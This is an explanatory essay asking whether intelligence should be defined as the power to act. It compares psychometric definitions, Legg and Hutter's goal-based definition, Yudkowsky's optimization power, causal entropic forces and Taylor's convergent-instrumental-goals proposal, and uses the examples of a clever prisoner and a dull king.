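# Should the power to act on one's own initiative be equated with intelligence?

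## What intelligence, power and initiative mean

Most people use the word "intelligence" for the capacity to learn, reason and solve problems. Some definitions, many of them from research on artificial intelligence (AI), instead call a being intelligent if it reaches its goals or can do whatever it chooses. Taken to the extreme, this approach equates intelligence with the power to act on one's own initiative. Related proposals define intelligence as the ability to maintain freedom of action, meaning a wide range of different actions or futures open to an agent. Critics reply that such definitions describe power, which also comes from money, official position, physical strength and other people's permission.

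Part of the dispute is verbal, since writers use "intelligence", "power" and "agency" in several senses each. Two imaginary people help to keep the senses apart. A gifted prisoner reasons well, learns languages from whatever books reach her and plays chess in her head, but she is locked in a cell. A king learns slowly and reasons badly, but when he gives an order an army marches. Most people would call the prisoner more intelligent, though the king can clearly bring about more.

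### Two uses of "intelligence"

The older technical use of "intelligence" comes from psychology. In 1905 the French psychologist Alfred Binet devised thirty short tasks for children with learning problems, such as naming parts of the body, comparing weights and counting coins. The scores predicted how well children did at school. In *Universal Intelligence*, the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) trace later tests, including IQ tests, back to Binet's. An IQ score compares a person with a larger group whose average is 100. People who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, and Charles Spearman named this correlation the g-factor, with g for "general intelligence". Some psychologists define intelligence as g.

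Others distrust g, and Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) collect their main complaints in *Unsocial Intelligence*. Factor analysis, the statistical method behind g, can show that a single common cause would explain the correlations, but it cannot rule out other causal arrangements that would produce the same scores. Another worry is circularity, because psychologists use intelligence tests to validate intelligence tests. Treating g only as shorthand for the correlations avoids much of this criticism.

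In an intelligence test, the examiner sets and explains the task and supplies the pencil and the quiet room, so neither a king's army nor a prisoner's locked door affects the score. This procedure removes nearly every influence except cognitive ability, meaning how well a system learns, reasons, models its surroundings and chooses plans. Schooling is a resource that still affects the score somewhat. Legg and Hutter point out that most standard tests measure knowledge and performance on one-off problems rather than learning over time, so a quick learner with little schooling may score badly.

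Psychologists have disagreed over whether intelligence includes initiative. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) contains some seventy definitions, including Binet's and Cyril Burt's. Binet held that the fundamental faculty in intelligence is judgement, which he also called good sense, practical sense and "initiative". His definition therefore makes some of the power to act part of what intelligence means. Burt wanted measurements of intelligence to exclude the effects of "the child's zeal, interest, industry, and the like".

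The goal-based use arose because AI researchers wanted a concept that would cover people, dogs, robots and chatbots, which a score relative to human peers could not do. Legg and Hutter looked for common features in the definitions they had collected. In most of them, intelligence is a property of an individual interacting with an environment, is related to success at some goal, and depends on adapting to goals and surroundings that the individual could not fully anticipate. From these features they drew their informal definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

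The definition leaves the goals open and mentions no particular mental capacity. Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning, planning and learning, and they allow that quite different capacities, including some that humans lack, could have the same effect. This makes the definition general enough for machines, but it also creates a problem, because success has causes other than thought. The dull king achieves many goals. The words "wide range of environments" count against him to some extent, since he would soon stop succeeding as a shepherd or a castaway. Legg and Hutter later turned their definition into a formula, but the informal version does not exclude success that comes from commanding an army.

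Several other definitions in Legg and Hutter's collection separate intelligence from the resources a person or system has. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", which excludes physical strength and money. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defined it as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, to reach goals, so the resources themselves are not part of intelligence. The psychologist Robert Sternberg, by contrast, defined "successful intelligence" as skill in achieving whatever one wants in life within one's own social and cultural setting. This definition still describes a skill rather than power, but it comes much closer to equating intelligence with success.

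Legg and Hutter's definition remains a standard point of reference. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), for example, reviews it alongside others. People may never agree on any definition. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that intelligence is a "thick" concept, one that both describes a thing and evaluates it, so choosing a definition is partly choosing what to value. One of their examples is a test Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed for AI systems, which is to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. The designers of such a test have decided that making money is a good sign of capability. They have also given every candidate the same starting capital, whereas people in real life, such as prisoners and kings, start with very different resources.

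### Power, resources and opportunity

Power here means what an agent can bring about if it chooses, whatever the source. In *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes (1651) defined a man's power as "his present means, to obtain some future apparent Good", and divided it into two kinds. Natural power consists of outstanding faculties of body or mind, such as strength, prudence and eloquence. Instrumental power, such as riches, reputation, friends and good luck, is gained through natural power or by fortune, and is a means to gain more. On this account, a good mind is one kind of power among many. The prisoner has a lot of natural power but almost no instrumental power, while the king inherited nearly all of his power.

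Resources are means outside an agent's cognitive ability that help it to act, such as money, tools, allies and office. They correspond roughly to what Hobbes called instrumental power. Physical strength is also a resource, although Hobbes counted it as natural power. Opportunities are circumstances that let an agent use an ability it already has, such as an unlocked door or a granted permission.

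The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) illustrates this last difference with a tennis player. A trained player at the service line, racquet in hand, has the specific ability to serve because nothing prevents her from doing so. When she is miles from any court and has no racquet, she keeps the general ability but loses the specific one. Likewise, the prisoner has the general ability to walk to the sea but not the specific one. The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin also distinguishes narrow abilities, which depend only on an agent's internal constitution, from wide ones, which also depend on the surroundings. An exact physical copy of the king, living as a stranger in another country, would have all his narrow abilities but lack his wide ability to move soldiers.

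"General" has a second meaning that is easy to confuse with this one. Kittle, in *On General and Non-General Abilities*, points out that an ability may be general because one can have it without any opportunity to use it, or because it covers a wide range of circumstances, and that it can be general in one sense without being general in the other. A tennis player who can serve only in perfect weather keeps that ability when she has no racquet, but it covers very few circumstances. Legg and Hutter's "wide range of environments" refers to the range of circumstances, not to whether an agent has the opportunity to act today.

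Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argue that this disposition belongs to an agent together with its context, not to the agent alone. Their model is a simple circuit. A battery, a wire and a socket will together light a bulb that someone screws in, but no single part or pair of parts has that disposition. In the same way, they argue, an agent's successful performance will generally not persist when its context changes, so the disposition cannot belong to the agent alone. If they are right, the locked door is part of what fixes the prisoner's intelligence. This is hard to accept, though, because Barack and Jaegle themselves conclude that intelligence is incommensurable among agents, and on that view the ordinary judgement that the prisoner is simply cleverer than the king has no clear sense. The tennis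 case also suggests a reply, since people do credit a player with her serve when the racquet is gone, and seem to be talking about something real.

### Agency and initiative

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes an agent as a being with the capacity to act. On the standard account in philosophy, acting means doing something intentionally and, usually, for a reason. This standard is fairly demanding, and some philosophers recognise a "minimal agency" in simple organisms that have no beliefs or intentions. It therefore seems best to think of agency as the capacity to pursue goals by acting, which varies in kind and degree.

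In looser usage, agency also depends on one's surroundings. A short definition on LessWrong, a discussion site with a large AI following, describes agency as acting effectively to achieve one's goals. One can then lack it for internal reasons, like a rock, or for external ones, like a child whom adults allow no freedom. By this standard the prisoner has little agency. But using one word for all these cases hides the difference between the rock, which lacks the capacity to act, and the child and the prisoner, who have the capacity but lack the opportunity.

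Initiative is the part of agency that involves starting an action or setting a goal without prompting. Popular writers often treat it as the whole of agency. One Useful Thing's *Agency and Agents*, a 2026 newsletter post, opens with "Agency is the initiative to act." Philosophers widely agree that agency involves initiation by the agent, but they dispute what initiation is. Some think it is just causation by the agent's own desires and intentions, while others think it is a power to begin something spontaneously, for no reason at all. There may also be agency without initiation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* cite Kieran Setiya's argument that guiding an action can be enough, even if the agent did not start it. An example would be a king who never proposes anything but steers and corrects the projects his ministers bring him. The prisoner may well have more initiative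 than he does, since she can start a petition or a novel.

In everyday speech, people already contrast cleverness with initiative. In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, wrote "Agency > Intelligence", and The Datable's *Agency Beats Intelligence in AI Development* took up the formula that spring. Osmani (2025), in *High Agency Matters*, quotes Karpathy as writing that agency is "significantly more powerful and significantly more scarce", and that he had this "intuitively wrong for decades". Osmani also cites a thought experiment from the investor Paul Graham, which starts with someone who has full marks for both intelligence and determination. Reducing the determination leaves a brilliant person who gets nothing done, while reducing the intelligence instead leaves someone who may still get rich.

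Karpathy and his readers compare agency with intelligence, so they do not use the words as synonyms. Their comparisons are weak evidence about which trait brings more success. In a reply titled *Agency vs Intelligence*, the forum user ArisC suspected Karpathy of generalising from his own experience, because enterprise counts for a lot in the chaos of technology firms, while settings with well-established processes reward intelligence more. The Datable argues that agency wins only above some minimum of intelligence. The popular notion of agency also combines several things. Osmani's version includes self-confidence, determination and follow-through as well as initiative. Pashia (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Agency*, objects that people sell agency as a "superpower" while ignoring community and enabling conditions, which amounts to telling people to pull themselves up by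 their bootstraps. In the terms used above, much of what passes for agency in successful people is resources and opportunity.

### Control over arbitrary actions

The power that some would equate with intelligence is control over arbitrary actions, meaning the ability to carry out any action at all in the service of any goal. "Arbitrary" has its mathematical sense of "any whatsoever" here, not "random". On the best-known philosophical analysis of ability, in the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, an agent S has the ability to do A if and only if S would do A if S tried to do A. Philosophers have raised many objections to this analysis, but it serves as a first approximation. No real agent has such control over everything, so it is always a matter of degree, and an agent has more of it the more numerous and varied the actions it would do if it tried.

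The word "control" excludes luck. Someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll a six in what the philosopher Alfred Mele calls the simple sense, but had no ability to do so intentionally. Suppose the prisoner's door has a combination lock on the inside. She can turn the dial to any sequence, and one of the sequences opens the door. She can therefore open it in the simple sense, but in the sense that involves control she can open it only once she has worked out the combination.

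The lock also shows that how much thought it takes to control an action depends on how the action is described. One event can be described in several ways. A householder who turns on the light may also alert a burglar without meaning to. If actions are described as bare movements, such as turning a dial or signing an order, controlling them takes little thought, and the king has as much control as anyone. If they are described as outcomes, such as opening the door or winning the war, controlling them often requires knowing which movements lead to those outcomes, which takes some cognitive ability. Someone who equates the power to act with intelligence will therefore want to describe actions as outcomes. But an agent may bring about an outcome by knowing how, or by ordering someone else who knows how, and the description does not distinguish the two.

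### Three claims and four positions

A person who links intelligence with the power to act may be making any of three claims. The strongest is that intelligence is this power. A more cautious claim is that the power to act is the best measure of intelligence, whatever intelligence itself may be. But just as a thermometer reads too high in full sun, a measure based on results may overrate a king's intelligence, because some of his power comes from his position. The third claim is that intelligence requires the power to act, which would not make them the same thing.

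Legg and Hutter's position is somewhere between equating intelligence with the ability to achieve goals and treating that ability as a measure of intelligence. They offer their sentence as a definition, yet they grant that an agent could perhaps be intelligent "in an abstract sense" with no goal to apply its intelligence to. They set this possibility aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequences, which is a reason based on what observers can detect.

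Those who say intelligence requires power usually mean agency, not authority over others. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, presents agency, the capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents, as central to the development of intelligence in natural and artificial systems. That is a claim about how intelligence arises. Saying that intelligence cannot continue without agency is a further claim, and the example of a person who becomes completely paralysed after forty years of learning by acting is a reason to be cautious about it.

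Four positions follow, according to which of these claims a person accepts.

| Position | Intelligence is power to act | Power to act is the proper measure of intelligence | Intelligence requires agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equating view | Yes, in its strong form | Yes | Yes, if the identity holds |
| Separating view | No | No | Undecided |
| Independence view | No | No | No |
| Dependence view | No | Undecided | Yes |

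On the equating view, intelligence is the power to act, or at least is rightly measured by it. The separating view defines intelligence apart from power and treats it as at most one source of power. On the independence view, intelligence and agency can each exist without the other. On the dependence view, intelligence needs agency in order to arise or to exist, though the two are not identical. Some of these views can be combined. For example, one can hold both the separating and dependence views by believing that a king's army has nothing to do with his intelligence and that no mind ever became intelligent without acting. The strong form of the equating view cannot be combined with any of the others. It also has the awkward consequence that a dull king is more intelligent than a clever prisoner, unless its defenders can explain why the king's army does not count.

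## The case for defining intelligence as the power to act

People who link intelligence with the power to act usually mean a power that belongs to the agent itself, rather than the kind held by kings and armies, which makes their view easier to defend. Some define intelligence as the power to reach a chosen outcome, others define it as the tendency to keep many outcomes within reach, and one recent proposal tries to accommodate both ideas.

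### Spinoza on thinking and acting

In his *Ethics* (1677), the Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza linked the mind's power to think to the body's power to act. In the scholium (an explanatory note) to proposition 13 of Part 2, he writes that the more capable a body is than other bodies of doing or undergoing many things at once, the more things its mind can perceive at once. He adds that the more a body's actions depend on itself alone, the more distinctly its mind can understand. In proposition 11 of Part 3, he extends the parallel to changes over time. The idea of anything that helps or hinders the body's power to act, he writes, also helps or hinders the mind's power to think.

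Spinoza held that mind and body are one and the same thing, which we can conceive either as something that thinks or as something that takes up space, so an increase in the power of one is an increase in the power of the other. He denied that mind and body act on each other, so he did not mean that a clever mind makes its body powerful. He later gives the example of an infant, whose body can do very little and depends heavily on outside causes, and whose mind is aware of almost nothing.

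This version of the equating view handles the dull king fairly well. His army is not part of his body, and because his victories depend on thousands of other bodies, they do not make his understanding more distinct. The prisoner is a harder case, because a cell restricts what her body can do and undergo. Spinoza's followers could answer that her body keeps its constitution, including a brain that can do many things at once. But if brain activity counts as bodily power, the parallel links thinking with the physical capacities that make it possible, and no longer links intelligence with power over the outside world. Someone who wants to separate intelligence from power could accept that.

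### Steering towards preferred outcomes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and the founder of LessWrong, offers a more practical version in *Aiming at the Target* (2008), which starts from a puzzle about chess. An ordinary player who faces Garry Kasparov, then the most famous player in the world, cannot predict Kasparov's moves but can confidently predict that Kasparov will win. The player can predict the outcome because they know where Kasparov wants to steer the game and how well he can steer it.

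To generalise from chess, Yudkowsky describes what an agent wants by a preference ordering, which ranks possible outcomes from worst to best and allows ties. He then imagines all the outcomes inside a huge circle, with the agent's favourites at the centre. An agent that keeps hitting points near the centre has good aim. The more intelligent he believes an agent to be, the more he expects an outcome high in its ordering. A more intelligent agent need not always win, but he expects it to "lose less badly" against a powerful enemy. The prisoner could count as intelligent in this way, by making more of life in a cell than most people would.

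Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) turns the picture into a number. Take all the possible outcomes, and count those that the agent likes at least as much as the one it got. The smaller this group is, the smaller the target the agent hit. If there are N possible outcomes and n of them are at least as good as the actual one, then

optimization power = log₂(N / n) bits.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of an agent that achieves the second best of eight outcomes. Two outcomes are at least that good, so N / n is 8 / 2 = 4, and the agent has exerted 2 bits of optimisation. The best outcome would have counted as 3 bits and the worst as 0. Each additional bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, so 20 bits are enough to reach the top millionth.

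The same measure applies to the prisoner's combination lock. If the lock has three dials with ten digits each, it has 1,000 combinations, so opening it takes almost 10 bits if each combination counts as one outcome. Counting only two outcomes, "open" and "shut", would give 1 bit for the same feat. The measure therefore needs a baseline, an estimate of how likely each outcome would be if nobody were steering, and the result is only as reliable as that estimate.

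Another difficulty is that a prisoner who guessed the right combination by luck on the first try would also score 10 bits. Yudkowsky suggests scoring the plan instead of the result, which an observer could do by knowing the plan's probable consequences and how strongly the agent values each. The score would depend on how few of the possible plans have an expected value at least as high. This would exclude the lucky guess, because its expected value was poor.

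The observer also has to know what the agent wants. After thirty coin tosses, one could claim that some mind wanted exactly the sequence that came up, whatever it was, and credit that mind with 30 bits. Yudkowsky proposes using part of the evidence to infer the agent's preferences and the rest to test predictions based on them. Assuming a mind makes an explanation more complicated, so the assumption has to improve the predictions enough to justify the added complexity. Assuming a mind behind the coin tosses fails this test because it doesn't help predict the next thirty.

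Even with these repairs, the number measures what an agent achieved, not how hard it had to think. One reader of the post imagined two landscapes of equal size, one with a single hill and one with many. Walking uphill is enough to find the summit of the first, while finding the highest summit in the second takes a much better search. Yet both searches may score the same number of bits. Yudkowsky replied that this example was about effort, which he was not trying to measure, and that one searcher may fail at a problem another finds easy.

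Yudkowsky defines intelligence as *efficient* optimization across many domains, so he divides results by the resources used. This is also his answer to the charge that he has only defined power. In the discussion under the post, he wrote that he does not "directly equate intelligence to some number of bits of raw optimization power". He regards natural selection as a powerful optimization process, since it has produced rabbits and butterflies, but calls it stupid by human standards because it uses so much time and material.

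His later account gives intelligence two components, prediction and steering. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine and a hamster's muscles have little in common inside, but both are engines because they turn other kinds of energy into motion. Similarly, anything that predicts and steers is intelligent to that extent, however it works inside. The stock market predicts company earnings, and the chess program Stockfish steers the board towards checkmate. Only steering is a power to act, so on this account a system could do much of the work of intelligence by predicting, while bringing about very little.

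Yudkowsky and Soares add, however, that good prediction takes steering. Physicists who want to predict the world have to design experiments, and if they find halfway through that they need stronger magnets, they have to change their plans. Even choosing which thoughts to think, and in what order, is a kind of steering. If they are right, the prisoner playing chess in her head does have some power to act, though only over her own thoughts.

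### Keeping as many futures open as possible

Yudkowsky's agents narrow the future to a few outcomes they like. The physicist Alexander Wissner-Gross and the mathematician Cameron Freer proposed nearly the opposite in *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), suggesting that intelligent-looking behaviour arises when a system moves so as to keep the greatest variety of futures open. Wissner-Gross later generalised from this work in Edge's *Intelligence As a Property*, arguing that intelligence is a process that "attempts to maximize future freedom of action" rather than a static property.

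Wissner-Gross and Freer's idea builds on entropic forces, which physicists already knew about. A stretched rubber band pulls back largely because its long molecules have far more ways to be crumpled than straight, and random motion carries them towards the more numerous arrangements. The pull is proportional to the temperature and to how steeply the entropy rises from one state to the next. Wissner-Gross and Freer keep the form of this law but count whole futures instead of present arrangements.

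They begin with a system in its present state X and consider every path it might follow up to some time τ from now, called the horizon. Each path has a probability, given the random disturbances in the surroundings. The *causal path entropy* measures how varied these paths are. With a finite list of paths, it would be

S(X, τ) = −k Σ p ln p,

where p is the probability of a path, the sum runs over all the paths, and k is a physical constant. Since real paths are continuous, the paper uses an integral in place of the sum.

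Suppose that four futures are open from one position, each with a probability of 25%. If we leave out the constant and use logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 2 bits. From another position the same four futures are open, but one has a probability of 70% and the others 10% each, so the entropy is about 1.36 bits. By this measure, a position offers less freedom when one future is much more likely than the others, even if the number of possible futures is the same.

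The force pushes the system towards states with more varied futures:

F(X, τ) = Tc ∇S(X, τ).

∇S is the gradient of the path entropy, so it points in the direction in which the variety of futures grows fastest. Tc, which the paper calls the causal path temperature, sets how hard the force pushes in that direction.

Wissner-Gross and Freer tried this force in four computer simulations. In the simplest, the force moved a particle in a two-dimensional box to the centre, where it had more places to go than it would near a wall. In the next, a pole hung down from a cart that could roll from side to side. The force acted only on the cart, yet the cart swung the pole up and balanced it upright. An upright pole takes little energy to tip to any other angle, so it has more possible futures than one hanging down.

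For the other two simulations, they adapted tests used on animals. In the tool-use puzzle, a large disc stood for the animal. One small disc lay inside a tube too narrow for the large disc to enter, and another lay outside. The large disc knocked the outside disc into the tube, where it hit the trapped disc and released it. The large disc could then push the freed disc directly. The formula counts this as a gain because path entropy includes the possible movements of every object in the system, not only the one the force acts on.

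In the cooperation puzzle, two discs representing animals sat in separate compartments, each with a handle attached to a shared string. If both pulled together, the string brought a target disc within reach. Wissner-Gross and Freer chose the masses and friction so that pulling together worked much better than pulling alone, and placed the two discs unevenly so that badly timed pulls would drag the string away from one of them. A separate force acted on each of the two discs. They lined up with each other, pushed down on the handles at the same time and brought in the target, which both could then push around.

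These results are striking because the formula has no terms for balance, tools or cooperation, and nobody programmed the discs to fetch anything. The proposal also offers a reasonable answer to the example of the king, because the force depends on the gradient of the entropy, not on its amount. At the centre of the box, where the particle has the most freedom, the force is zero. An heir therefore shows no intelligence merely by starting out with many options. He would show it by moving towards still more options, or by keeping the ones he has when events threaten them.

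### Strength, foresight and the missing planner

*Causal Entropic Forces* distinguishes an agent's strength, Tc, from its ability to anticipate the future, the horizon τ. Wissner-Gross and Freer found interesting behaviour only when both were large enough. The push on the cart had to supply more energy than it takes to lift the pole, and the horizon had to be longer than the pole takes to swing through half a circle. In principle, one could give a cart excellent foresight and a feeble motor, like the prisoner, or a powerful motor and hardly any foresight, like the king. The power to keep options open therefore combines two separate quantities, and only foresight resembles cognitive ability.

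Finding the direction of the force requires working out which futures are possible from each position and how likely they are. The discs have no parts that could do this, so in the simulations the computer did it, using the exact laws of the disc's small world. Wissner-Gross and Freer recognise that a real agent would have to do this work itself, and suggest that it might sample possible futures from a learned model of the world. But learning a model and using it to look ahead are central examples of cognitive ability, so the force is better seen as a proposal about what an intelligent agent uses its models for than as a replacement for them.

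*The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014), which applied the same principle to groups of moving agents, similarly treats it as a claim about what an observer knows. The observer assumes as little as possible about which future an agent will take, and from this works out what the agent is likely to do now. On this reading, the principle can help predict behaviour without requiring any new force in nature.

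Physicists and AI researchers criticised the original proposal on several grounds. The neurophysicist Hilbert Kappen argued in *Comment* (2013) that if time passes in small steps and the random disturbances are equally strong everywhere, the path entropy is the same for every starting point. Moving the starting point shifts all the futures without making them more varied, so the entropy gradient is zero and there is no force. If time is continuous, the entropy also depends on a reference process that the original paper does not specify.

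The walls may be part of the answer. The simulations treat any path that leaves the permitted region as impossible, so a particle near a wall does have fewer futures than one in the middle. Wissner-Gross and Freer also state that the force disappears if the laws of motion are the same at every position. But this reply makes the amount of freedom depend on where the modeller puts the walls and the noise. The force also disappears when nothing is random, because each state then has exactly one future. The formula therefore counts what might happen to an agent as well as what the agent could choose. A castaway on a raft in a storm might end up on any of a hundred beaches but can't control which one. A related measure called empowerment avoids this problem by counting only the differences that the agent's own actions can make.

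The best-known attack is *A Grand Unified Theory of Everything* (2013), a New Yorker article in which the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis called the physics make-believe, since ordinary objects do not behave as if such a force acted on them. They also thought the theory was poor psychology. An ape that can choose between a grape and a piece of cucumber takes the grape rather than waiting to keep its options open, and people deliberately give up options when they marry without being stupid for doing so. The science writer Philip Ball at first protested against the article. In *Stuck in the middle again* (2013), he still found the original paper interesting and "quite soberly presented", but concluded that Marcus and Davis were mainly criticising wider claims that Wissner-Gross made in a video for his start-up, Entropica.

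The grape is still a problem for anyone who defines intelligence as maximizing freedom of action. Options are valuable mostly because an agent may later use them, and using one generally means giving up others. Yudkowsky's measure easily accounts for the grape, because the ape gets what it prefers. But that measure is harder to apply to an agent whose preferences nobody knows. The wish to keep options open seems more helpful in that case, since open options are useful to agents with very different aims.

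### Goals that help with almost any purpose

Jessica Taylor's *Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* (August 11, 2025) addresses how to compare agents that want different things. Taylor, who posts on LessWrong as "jessicata", once worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. The formula Legg and Hutter made from their definition of intelligence scores agents by how much reward they collect, so an agent that cares about something else will score badly, however skilled it is. Taylor's example is a machine that wants only to make paperclips. Such a machine would make few staples, but that would not show that it lacks intelligence.

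Two machines with the same abilities, one making paperclips and the other staples, would behave alike for a long time. Both would look for energy, for instance by learning to exploit nuclear reactions in stars. Writers on AI call goals that help in reaching almost any other goal *convergent instrumental goals*. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* adds machines whose goals are to make diamonds, to keep a single button pressed and to bring about a flourishing civilisation among the stars. All of them would benefit from efficient ways of moving matter and energy.

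Taylor's rough definition is that an agent is intelligent "to the extent it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals". Because of the words "tends to", an agent with a good strategy can still count as intelligent if bad luck makes it fail in one setting but it succeeds in most. The words also weaken the king's claim to intelligence, as does Legg and Hutter's "wide range of environments", because he would start most trials without a kingdom.

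An observer can apply this definition without first finding out what an agent ultimately wants. In *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a traveller who finds alien machinery in space, with cables that carry huge currents without resistance at high temperatures. The traveller could recognise the cables as an excellent way to move electricity without knowing what the aliens wanted the electricity for.

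Taylor would use such a measure to test the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal (*The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom, 2012). The test requires a measure of intelligence that does not already assume a particular goal. Taylor suggests taking a family of agents with the same basic design, picking out those that are equally good at achieving convergent instrumental goals, and looking at how their behaviour still differs. If the remaining differences behave like goals, one has worked backwards from the agents' intelligence to their goals.

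Nick Land, a British philosopher who wrote the blog Xenosystems, partly inspired the new definition. Taylor quotes Land's claim that intelligence solves problems by guiding behaviour to produce "local extropy", meaning order, the opposite of entropy. Land takes "the avoidance of probable outcomes" as the sign of intelligence. This is close to Yudkowsky's bits, which also measure how improbable a result would have been without steering. Taylor argues that bringing about very specific outcomes involves pursuing convergent instrumental goals, and that Land's account is therefore much the same as the new definition.

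Land goes further and treats more intelligence as good in itself. Taylor cites an interpreter of Land who writes as Insurrealist and defines intelligence as "the ability of a physical system to maximize its future freedom of action", which is almost identical to Wissner-Gross's wording. When a reader proposed a similar idea, Taylor pointed to the related proposals of causal entropic forces and empowerment. The definition appeals to Land's followers because they need not begin with any goal that philosophy has failed to justify. They can look at all the actions open to a system and work out afterwards what it seems to be pursuing.

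The reader had suggested that an agent is more intelligent the wider the range of goals it can successfully steer towards, which is very close to control over arbitrary actions. Taylor questioned whether a paperclip machine can steer towards a world without paperclips, since its goal means it never will. Taylor tentatively proposed splitting the machine, if possible, into a part that holds the goal and a part that does everything else. The second part could then steer towards many different worlds if given other goals. This resembles the philosophical view that being able to do something means that one would do it if one tried. But Taylor's answer works only for agents that divide neatly, and Taylor doubts that a mouse's brain, for example, contains a separate list of final goals.

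Taylor calls the definition rough and accepts that an agent's goals will affect its score. A machine that wants to die as soon as possible will gather few resources. Very impatient agents will usually do badly too, because they neglect preparations that would help them later. This result may be acceptable for the machine, but it is odd for people. A dying mathematician who cares only about finishing one proof this week would gather no money, allies or energy, so she would score poorly while doing the most difficult thinking of her life. Cyril Burt, who wanted to keep a child's zeal and industry out of measurements of intelligence, would have objected that the definition measures ambition as well as ability.

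Another of Taylor's readers accepted the connection but thought it should be a theorem, not a definition. Gathering resources makes sense only if an agent will have later turns in which to use them, but someone can also show intelligence in a single turn, for example by answering a math question. Taylor replied that tasks with many turns are generally more important and better suited to "intelligent agency". The proposal is limited to intelligence of that kind and leaves room for a narrower kind, being good at knowing things and guessing correctly. Taylor had set that notion aside at the start because discussions of advanced AI often need more than it covers.

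### Why define intelligence by what it can do?

Like Legg and Hutter's definition, these proposals have the advantage of not needing a list of human mental skills, so they can apply to octopuses, companies, computer programs and aliens.

This is a good reason to define intelligence by its effects, but the effects need not be actions. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* describes an equally general way to score predictions. A system assigns a probability to each possible answer, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave the true one. This works for any system that can express expectations, regardless of how much it can change the world. Prediction even has an advantage over steering, because good predictors converge on the same answers, while two equally skilled generals may steer towards opposite results. Someone who values generality could therefore define intelligence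 as predictive ability and leave out the power to act.

The stronger argument for including action concerns why people care about intelligence. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, another part of their book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that humans have won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry in the last thirty years, while chimpanzees have won none. Something about human brains has let people walk on the moon and given them control over the planet's fate. A definition that left this out would miss what most needs explaining. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that an AI that did scientific research thousands of times faster than the best scientists would transform the world whether or not anyone considered it "truly intelligent".

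*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the magazine Reason, accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of using sleight of hand to build their conclusion about dangerous machines into their definition of intelligence. The accusation is only partly fair. A definition cannot show that anyone will build a machine with great power to steer the world, or that such a machine would do harm, and they argue for these claims separately in their book. It would be cheating, however, to measure a system's intelligence by its answers to exam questions and then conclude, from the definition alone, that it can steer the world. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they have "no problem" with people who define the word differently for other purposes. If so, the importance of steering is a reason to study it, and "intelligence" is a convenient name for it, but neither point makes it a mistake to use the word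 for the prisoner's learning and reasoning alone.

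## The objection that such a definition measures power

A woman who inherits a fortune can do many things she could not do before, such as buying a newspaper company or hiring a team of lawyers, but few people would say the inheritance made her more intelligent. Those who distinguish intelligence from the power to act base their main argument on cases like this, in which a person's power changes but her intelligence does not.

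### One changes while the other stays the same

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If intelligence and power were the same property, nobody could gain or lose one of them without gaining or losing the other.
2. People can gain power without becoming more intelligent, for example by inheriting a fortune or taking up an office.
3. People can lose power without becoming less intelligent, for example when someone locks them in a cell.
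4. So intelligence and power are different properties.

The first premise follows from what it means for two properties to be the same. Either of the other premises is then enough to reach the conclusion, but the argument is harder to rebut with both. Someone who equates intelligence with the power to act on one's own initiative might reply to the second premise that money buys good schools and good food, which improve how people think. But those improvements take years, whereas the heiress can hire the lawyers at once. A locked door limits the prisoner just as quickly, yet on her first night in the cell she reasons as well as she did that morning.

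Intelligence can also change while power stays the same. If the prisoner spends ten years teaching herself mathematics, her cognitive ability grows, but she still can't leave her cell. The king could lose much of his memory in old age and still command the same army, as long as his generals kept obeying him.

Power and intelligence can be different properties and still be closely connected. A rectangle's area is not its width, since making the rectangle taller increases its area without making it wider. But width contributes to area, and among rectangles of the same height, the one with the largest area is also the widest. Intelligence may contribute to power in a similar way. If so, results could be a fair measure of intelligence among people with equal resources and opportunities, but not between a prisoner and a king.

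A defender could reject the second premise and insist that the heiress did become more intelligent on Monday. One problem is that intelligence would then no longer explain success. *The Futility of Intelligence*, an online discussion, includes a comparison with the word "fast". We learn something when we hear that a cheetah will win a race because it is fast, since it might instead win because it had a head start or because the other animals weren't trying. If "fast" meant "wins races", the explanation would be empty. Likewise, someone who hears that a general won a battle through intelligence learns that she did not win merely by having more soldiers. If having more soldiers made her more intelligent, we would learn much less from the explanation.

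### What Yudkowsky's readers said

One reader of *Aiming at the Target*, Yudkowsky's post of October 26, 2008, asked in the comments how he avoided conflating intelligence with power. The reader pointed out that being cleverer would help them steer the world, but so would being much richer or better connected. A commenter called Vladimir replied that intelligence is like the quality of an engine. Someone can drive a perfect car into a pool, and a car's performance on one track does not define how good its engine is.

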